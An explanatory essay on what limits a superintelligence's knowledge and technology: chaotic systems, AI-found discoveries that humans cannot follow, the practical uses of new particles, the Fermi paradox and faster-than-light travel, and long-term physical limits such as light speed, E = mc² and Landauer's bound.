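In a chaotic system, small errors grow by a constant factor in each fixed period until they make prediction useless. The Solar System is chaotic, though it takes millions of years to show. Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 metres in ten million years and to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in a hundred million years. The error therefore doubles about every three million years, and the time before a prediction fails is

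3 million years × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error).

If the starting error in the Earth's position is 15 metres and the tolerable error is 150 million kilometres, the error can grow by a factor of 10¹⁰ before the prediction fails. That is about 33 doublings at roughly three million years each, or a hundred million years in total. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately, to 1.5 centimetres, would allow only ten more doublings, since a thousand is nearly 2¹⁰, and the prediction would last 30 million years longer. A further thousandfold improvement, to 0.015 millimetres, would add another 30 million years.

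Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict, because better measurements extend predictions only slightly and quantum uncertainty eventually prevents further improvement. If each bounce of a pinball multiplied an error by ten, an uncertainty the size of an atom would grow to a centimetre in eight bounces. Better measurements help even less with weather. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each refinement adds less forecasting time than the last. He put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two or three weeks.

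Humans may still be far from the limit on prediction. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead. A stronger intelligence could also predict averages, such as the climate, even if it could not predict the weather on a given day. Heninger and Johnson accept that it might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

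Commenters on their post add that an intelligence can act as well as predict. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and in a chaotic system a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect. But the player has to keep watching and correcting, because the effect of each push soon becomes unpredictable too.

Chaos limits prediction much more than it limits the discovery of laws. Newton could find the law of gravity from the motions of a chaotic Solar System because those motions are almost perfectly regular over a few centuries. Physicists can test a proposed law over short periods and start again from new measurements before the errors grow large. Chaos can even help, since a slightly wrong value for a constant soon produces visibly wrong predictions. It makes a law harder to find when the law acted only long ago and its traces have since passed through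 a chaotic process, because today's imperfect measurements may not be enough to reconstruct them.

Relativity sets a different limit on knowledge of the universe as a whole. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that Einstein's equations allow universes with different overall shapes that no observer inside them could tell apart, even one who lived forever, because light from the parts that differ would never reach the observer. So any intelligence, however strong, might know the equations and still be unable to learn the overall shape of its universe.

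### Discoveries that humans cannot follow

A stronger intelligence might find a missing law and be unable to explain it to anyone. Weaker programs have already designed experiments that physicists struggled to understand. Krenn and Champion report that Krenn and his co-workers spent half a year studying the gravitational-wave detectors their program designed and still did not understand the overall idea behind them. They could explain some features and check by calculation that the designs should work. In an earlier case, a program found an unfamiliar way to entangle photons, which the physicists took some weeks to understand.

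Krenn and Champion take their idea of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognize without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gravity can tell that a planet moved closer to the Sun will orbit faster. Krenn used this idea to build the program Theseus, which presents its designs as simple diagrams of points and lines. One of these diagrams let his team see at once why a method for entangling simple quantum systems worked, and they extended the method to more complex systems.

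Krenn and Champion want to build AI teachers that answer questions and set exercises, much as a human teacher would. If Deutsch is right, a good enough teacher would always succeed given enough time, but if McGinn is right, some lessons would fail however good the teacher was.

People can check a result they don't understand. In Malone's article, the physicist David Sutherland says reproducing an AI system's results matters more than interpreting how it reached them. Another physicist, Admir Greljo, says humans could verify an AI's discovery by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Mathematicians have faced a similar problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, too many to follow by hand. Some mathematicians objected at first, but nearly all now accept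 the theorem.

Physicists have long counted results as discoveries before anyone could explain them. Onnes discovered superconductivity 46 years before there was a theory of it. If a machine predicted an unknown particle at a specific mass and experiments then found it there, the machine would have made a discovery, even if nobody could follow its reasoning.

Accurate predictions are not enough to show that a machine has found a law of nature. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them very well but got the forces wrong. A machine's law would need to predict the results of new kinds of experiment, where continuing an old pattern would fail. Physicists could run those tests without understanding the law. If it kept passing them where the known laws gave different answers, the machine would have discovered a law of nature, and physicists would be using it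 much as most people use satellite navigation, without understanding the general relativity it relies on.

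## What an undiscovered law would change in practice

A new fundamental law would matter to physicists even if nobody could build anything with it. One argument that it could also transform technology starts with the problem of cooling a house.

### The air-conditioner argument

A stronger intelligence could perhaps use laws we don't know to do things we consider impossible. We may be in the same position as someone in the tenth century who wanted a cooler house. They might have thought of building it in a colder place or running a stream through the living room, but not of an air conditioner. Even with a complete blueprint, an engineer of the time would have had no reason to expect the machine to cool anything, because it relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that people did not yet know.

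An air conditioner's compressor squeezes a gas, which heats it. The hot gas loses heat to the outside air and condenses. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into pipes at low pressure, where it evaporates and absorbs heat from the rooms. The electric motor depends on electromagnetism, a fundamental law. But heating by compression and cooling by evaporation are derived principles, and people can use them without knowing what they follow from. Engineers built steam-powered refrigerating machines in the 1850s, when scientists still disagreed about whether atoms existed.

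Unlike the tenth-century engineer, physicists today already have the equations that govern even a strange device made of ordinary atoms, though they might be unable to solve them. In 1980, for example, nobody could have predicted from its recipe that the yttrium ceramic superconducts. A stronger intelligence could therefore probably surprise us with new devices as much as an air conditioner would have surprised people in the tenth century, but it would not need a new fundamental law.

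The known laws also rule out some blueprints. The most heat that an air conditioner can remove for each joule of electricity is

T_inside / (T_outside − T_inside),

with temperatures in kelvin. For a room at 25°C (298 K) on a day of 35°C, that is 298/10, or about 30 joules. Good household units manage about four. Physicists would rightly disbelieve anyone who claimed 100.

Even so, the calculation assumes that the heat goes into the outdoor air. In 2014 Aaswath Raman, Shanhui Fan and colleagues at Stanford reported a panel that stayed about 5 degrees cooler than the surrounding air in full sunshine, using no power. It reflects nearly all the sunlight and gives off infrared light that passes through the atmosphere into space, which is far colder than the air. The panel obeys the same law as every air conditioner, but it sends its heat into space instead of the outdoor air.

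### Whether technology could use a new particle

Carroll expects new fundamental physics to do little for technology. He calls the pion, which Cecil Powell's group discovered in cosmic rays in 1947, arguably the last fundamental discovery to be used in technology. In his view, the particles that remain either take a multi-billion-dollar accelerator to make and then decay within zeptoseconds (a zeptosecond is 10⁻²¹ seconds), or interact too weakly to manipulate. Even quantum computers rely on laws more than half a century old.

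Particle lifetimes support his argument. A charged pion lasts 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ seconds on average, long enough to travel about 8 metres near the speed of light, so physicists can form pions into beams. Doctors in the United States, Canada and Switzerland treated about a thousand cancer patients with pion beams from the 1970s to the 1990s, but stopped because the results were no better than those of cheaper treatments. A particle that lasts one zeptosecond travels at most about 3 × 10⁻¹³ metres, less than a hundredth of the width of an atom, unless it moves fast enough for time dilation to extend its life.

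There are a few counterexamples to Carroll's date. Materials scientists regularly use parity violation, which physicists discovered in 1957. Because of it, muons from pion decays emerge with their spins aligned, and each muon later tends to emit a positron along its spin. Researchers can therefore measure the magnetic field inside a superconductor by implanting muons in it and recording where the positrons go. Physicists first detected neutrinos in 1956, and have since used the antineutrinos from nuclear reactors to monitor the reactors' power. In 2012 a group at Fermilab used a neutrino beam to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock, at a tenth of a bit per second. None of these uses has changed daily life as electricity did, so they count against Carroll's date more than against his conclusion.

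Practical uses also tend to come long after discoveries. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but engineers had little need for it until they built navigation satellites in the 1970s. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) notes that a navigation system that ignored time dilation would accumulate errors of about 11 kilometres a day. Medical scanners began using positrons about forty years after the particle was discovered. Given such delays, it's too early to say that nobody will find a use for the discovery that neutrinos have mass.

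Carroll's two categories leave out particles that are rare and hard to make but live long and interact strongly with ordinary matter. Such a particle might trigger fusion, as the muon does. When a muon replaces an electron in a molecule of heavy hydrogen, it pulls the two nuclei about 200 times closer together, and they fuse without any heating. One muon can trigger about 150 fusions before it decays or sticks to a helium nucleus. Making a muon takes around 5 × 10⁹ eV and each fusion releases 1.8 × 10⁷ eV, so a muon would have to trigger about 280 fusions to release as much energy as it took to make. A heavier charged particle that lasted for years might do better if engineers could stop it from sticking to helium, but no experiment has found one.

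Physicists can sometimes put an upper limit on how useful a discovery could be before anyone makes it. Dark matter in the Solar System has an energy of roughly 3 × 10¹¹ eV per litre, and the Solar System moves through it at about 230 kilometres per second. A machine that turned all the dark matter passing through one square metre into electricity would produce about 11 watts. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, so dark matter would be a poor source of power near the Earth, whatever it turns out to be.

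### Surprises that need no new law

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that the bomb's designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

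*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) attributes the error to lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. The designers had counted on the other form, lithium-6, which turns into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The tritium then fuses with deuterium. They neglected lithium-7, but a fast enough neutron breaks it into helium, tritium and another neutron, so it supplied extra fuel. According to the paper, lithium-7 accounted for most of the bomb's energy. The designers understood the relevant theory and could have discovered the lithium-7 reaction through a laboratory measurement, without any new law.

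Nuclear fission was an even bigger surprise. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Five years later Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium splits when neutrons hit it. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained why, using known nuclear masses and the electric repulsion within the nucleus. Less than seven years after the discovery, the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs.

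How many such surprises remain depends on how many possibilities the rules allow. Nobody can surprise a competent player at noughts and crosses, because so few games are possible. Chess allows many more. In 2017 the program AlphaZero, starting from only the rules, learned in less than a day to beat one of the strongest chess programs, and some of its sacrifices astonished grandmasters. But it also rediscovered many openings that people had played for centuries. Materials and living cells allow far more arrangements than a chessboard, and people have explored them far less thoroughly than chess openings. A stronger intelligence should find many more surprises there, beyond the new consequences of known laws that AI systems have already worked out.

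### Why missing aliens are weak evidence about faster travel

If there are alien civilizations, some could have had billions of years to find the missing laws. If one of those laws allowed travel faster than light, one of them should probably have reached Earth by now. The absence of visible aliens is therefore some evidence that no such law exists.

This is a variant of the Fermi paradox, which *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) sets out as four premises: ours is not the only technological civilization in the Galaxy, it is a typical one, interstellar travel is not too difficult for civilizations slightly more advanced than ours, and colonizing the Galaxy takes a small fraction of its age. If all four were true, aliens should be here, so at least one is false, but the argument doesn't show which. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016)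 points out that Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was, doubted that interstellar travel was feasible, not that aliens existed.

Faster travel would make the absence of aliens more surprising, because they could come from other galaxies. Ships moving at 30 kilometres per second could occupy every planetary system in our galaxy within a billion years, according to a University of Maryland estimate. At that speed, a trip from Andromeda, the nearest big galaxy, would take 22 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. A universal speed limit also has an advantage over other explanations for the absence of aliens, because it applies to every civilization without exception. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) notes that a mechanism such as self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable, since even a few surviving civilizations could spread.

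However, ships slower than light could fill our own galaxy, and none seem to have reached us either. Something other than the speed of light must explain this. Perhaps civilizations are extremely rare or don't want to spread. Either could also explain why no faster ships have come.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* concludes that, given how little scientists know about the origin of life and intelligence, it was never unlikely that we would be alone in the observable universe. This limits how much the silence can show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that faster-than-light travel is possible and a 40 per cent chance that we are alone. Suppose also that any other civilization would certainly have come if it could travel faster than light, and certainly not otherwise. The probability of seeing nobody is then 0.4 if such travel is possible and 1 if it isn't.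 By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is possible falls from 10 per cent to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 4 per cent.

Even with assumptions this favourable to the inference, the odds change by a factor of only 2.5.

There may also be a selection effect. Colonists who arrived a billion years ago might have prevented humans from evolving, so we would find ourselves only on a planet that colonists had missed. How much this weakens the evidence is disputed. One could also run the argument in reverse. Centauri Dreams' *Starship Musings* (2013) suggests that if warp drive is possible, perhaps the only explanations left for the silence are that aliens are deliberately leaving us alone, as in a zoo, or that there aren't any.

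### Limits that long-term forecasts assume

Nobody can predict what people will invent in ten thousand years, so forecasters who look that far ahead usually work from physical limits, four of which appear often.

| Limit | Value | Way around it within the known laws | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 299,792 kilometres per second | Time dilation, which shortens a trip for the travellers | Exotic matter or a different law of gravity |
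| Energy from a kilogram of matter | 9 × 10¹⁶ joules | None known | A process that creates energy |
| Energy cost of erasing one bit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature | Colder computers, or computers that erase almost nothing | A failure of the second law of thermodynamics |
| Distance to the farthest reachable galaxies | about 16.5 billion light-years today | None known | Dark energy that fades away |

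Physicists disagree about how much it would take to break the first limit. Reiss and Feng say that travelling faster than light requires either a different law of gravity or an enormous amount of exotic matter with properties that no known matter has. *Motivating Emissions from Positive Energy Warp Bubbles* (2024) suggests that general relativity and known physics might allow a bubble of curved space to carry travellers up to the speed of light and potentially beyond. A design that Jared Fuchs and colleagues published in 2024 needs no negative energy, but it stays below the speed of light. Faster-than-light travel would also cause a deeper problem, because in special relativity anyone who can send signals faster than light in every frame of reference can also send them into the past.

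The light-speed limit may restrict a civilization less than people assume. A ship that accelerated at a comfortable 1 g could reach the centre of the Galaxy in 21 years of the crew's time, but tens of thousands of years would have passed at home by the time they returned. Reiss and Feng propose putting the whole civilization on fast ships. At a time dilation factor of 10⁴, crossing the 87,400 light-years of the Milky Way would take about nine years for the travellers and for their friends on other ships. Accelerating one kilogram to that speed takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, more than the world uses in a year. Reiss and Feng calculate that a civilization with the entire power output of a star could manage it.

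Einstein's E = mc² limits how much energy any fuel can release. The Sun's fusion of hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 per cent of that limit, so no fuel could be more than about 140 times better than fusion by weight. The hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test weighed over ten tonnes but converted only about 0.7 kilograms of matter into energy. A new law might make it possible to release the rest of the energy without breaking the limit. Some unified theories predict very heavy magnetic particles, called monopoles, that could make protons decay on contact. Dark energy is less promising, even if people could extract it, because a cubic kilometre of space contains only about half a joule.

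Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Today's computers use thousands of times more energy than this. A computer at 3 K could in principle erase bits with a hundredth of the heat required at room temperature. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid most erasure by making its steps reversible, so the formula limits computation less strictly than people sometimes assume. A small change to quantum mechanics could matter more. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that if its basic equation were even slightly nonlinear, quantum computers could quickly solve a huge class of problems that are probably out of reach otherwise. Experiments have found no sign of such nonlinearity.

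The fourth limit is the distance beyond which light that leaves today will never arrive, and it depends on dark energy staying constant. About 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe lie within that distance. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* argues that life made of matter could not last forever in any universe, but allows that strong gravity might change the shape of space enough for life or information to cross such boundaries.

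This is the least secure of the four limits. Physicists have tested relativity and the conservation of energy in many experiments, but they can only extrapolate how dark energy will behave over the next hundred billion years. If it faded to nothing, which the DESI anomaly makes at least conceivable, the expansion would slow down and every galaxy would eventually come within reach of light without anyone intervening.

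### Allowing for a flawed argument

Every one of these limits depends on an argument, and the argument could be mistaken. Ord and colleagues give a formula for taking this into account. If X is the event in question and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound. Scientists usually report only P(X | A).

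Suppose an argument gives X a chance of one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent chance of X if it is. These numbers are invented. The formula gives

10⁻⁶ × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 2,000. Nearly all of that comes from the second term, so making the original estimate more precise would achieve almost nothing.

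Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They accept that physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so 1 per cent may not be too pessimistic. The risk of a flawed argument matters most when the argument yields a tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the LHC would cause a disaster. No single argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

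Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways a scientific argument can fail. The theory may be inadequate, the model may leave something out, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculation. Castle Bravo is their example of a bad model. Their example of a bad theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which left out heat from radioactivity because nobody knew about it. But John Perry pointed out in 1895 that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through its interior than Kelvin assumed. Many geophysicists now think that assumption was Kelvin's bigger mistake. If so, physicists of the time could have corrected most of his error without any new law.

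Allowing for a flaw raises an estimate near zero, even if the flaw could just as easily make X less likely, because the estimate has hardly any room to fall. The same reasoning lowers estimates near 100 per cent, including any such estimate that the laws of everyday matter are complete.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on P(X | not A), which is mostly guesswork. If the 5 per cent in the example were one in 100,000, the total would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, barely above the original estimate. A flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion. In 1999 physicists calculated that the chance of an American collider turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a flaw. The calculation relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but observers can exist only on planets that have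 survived. When they corrected for this, the risk was even lower, at less than one in 10¹² per year.

Even if the usual argument that nothing can travel faster than light contains an error, the limit probably holds, because many experiments support relativity. A real exception might still be useless for travel. A probability of five per cent therefore seems too high for faster-than-light travel, but not for a mistake about how much of the universe we can reach.

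Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk of error. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But arguments in physics often share assumptions. Carroll, for example, relies on quantum field theory to exclude both unknown particles and unknown forces. If quantum field theory had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in some way that matters for ordinary objects, more experiments of the same kind would not reduce that chance. Physicists would have to test the shared assumption itself, for instance by searching for forces that depend on how particles are arranged.
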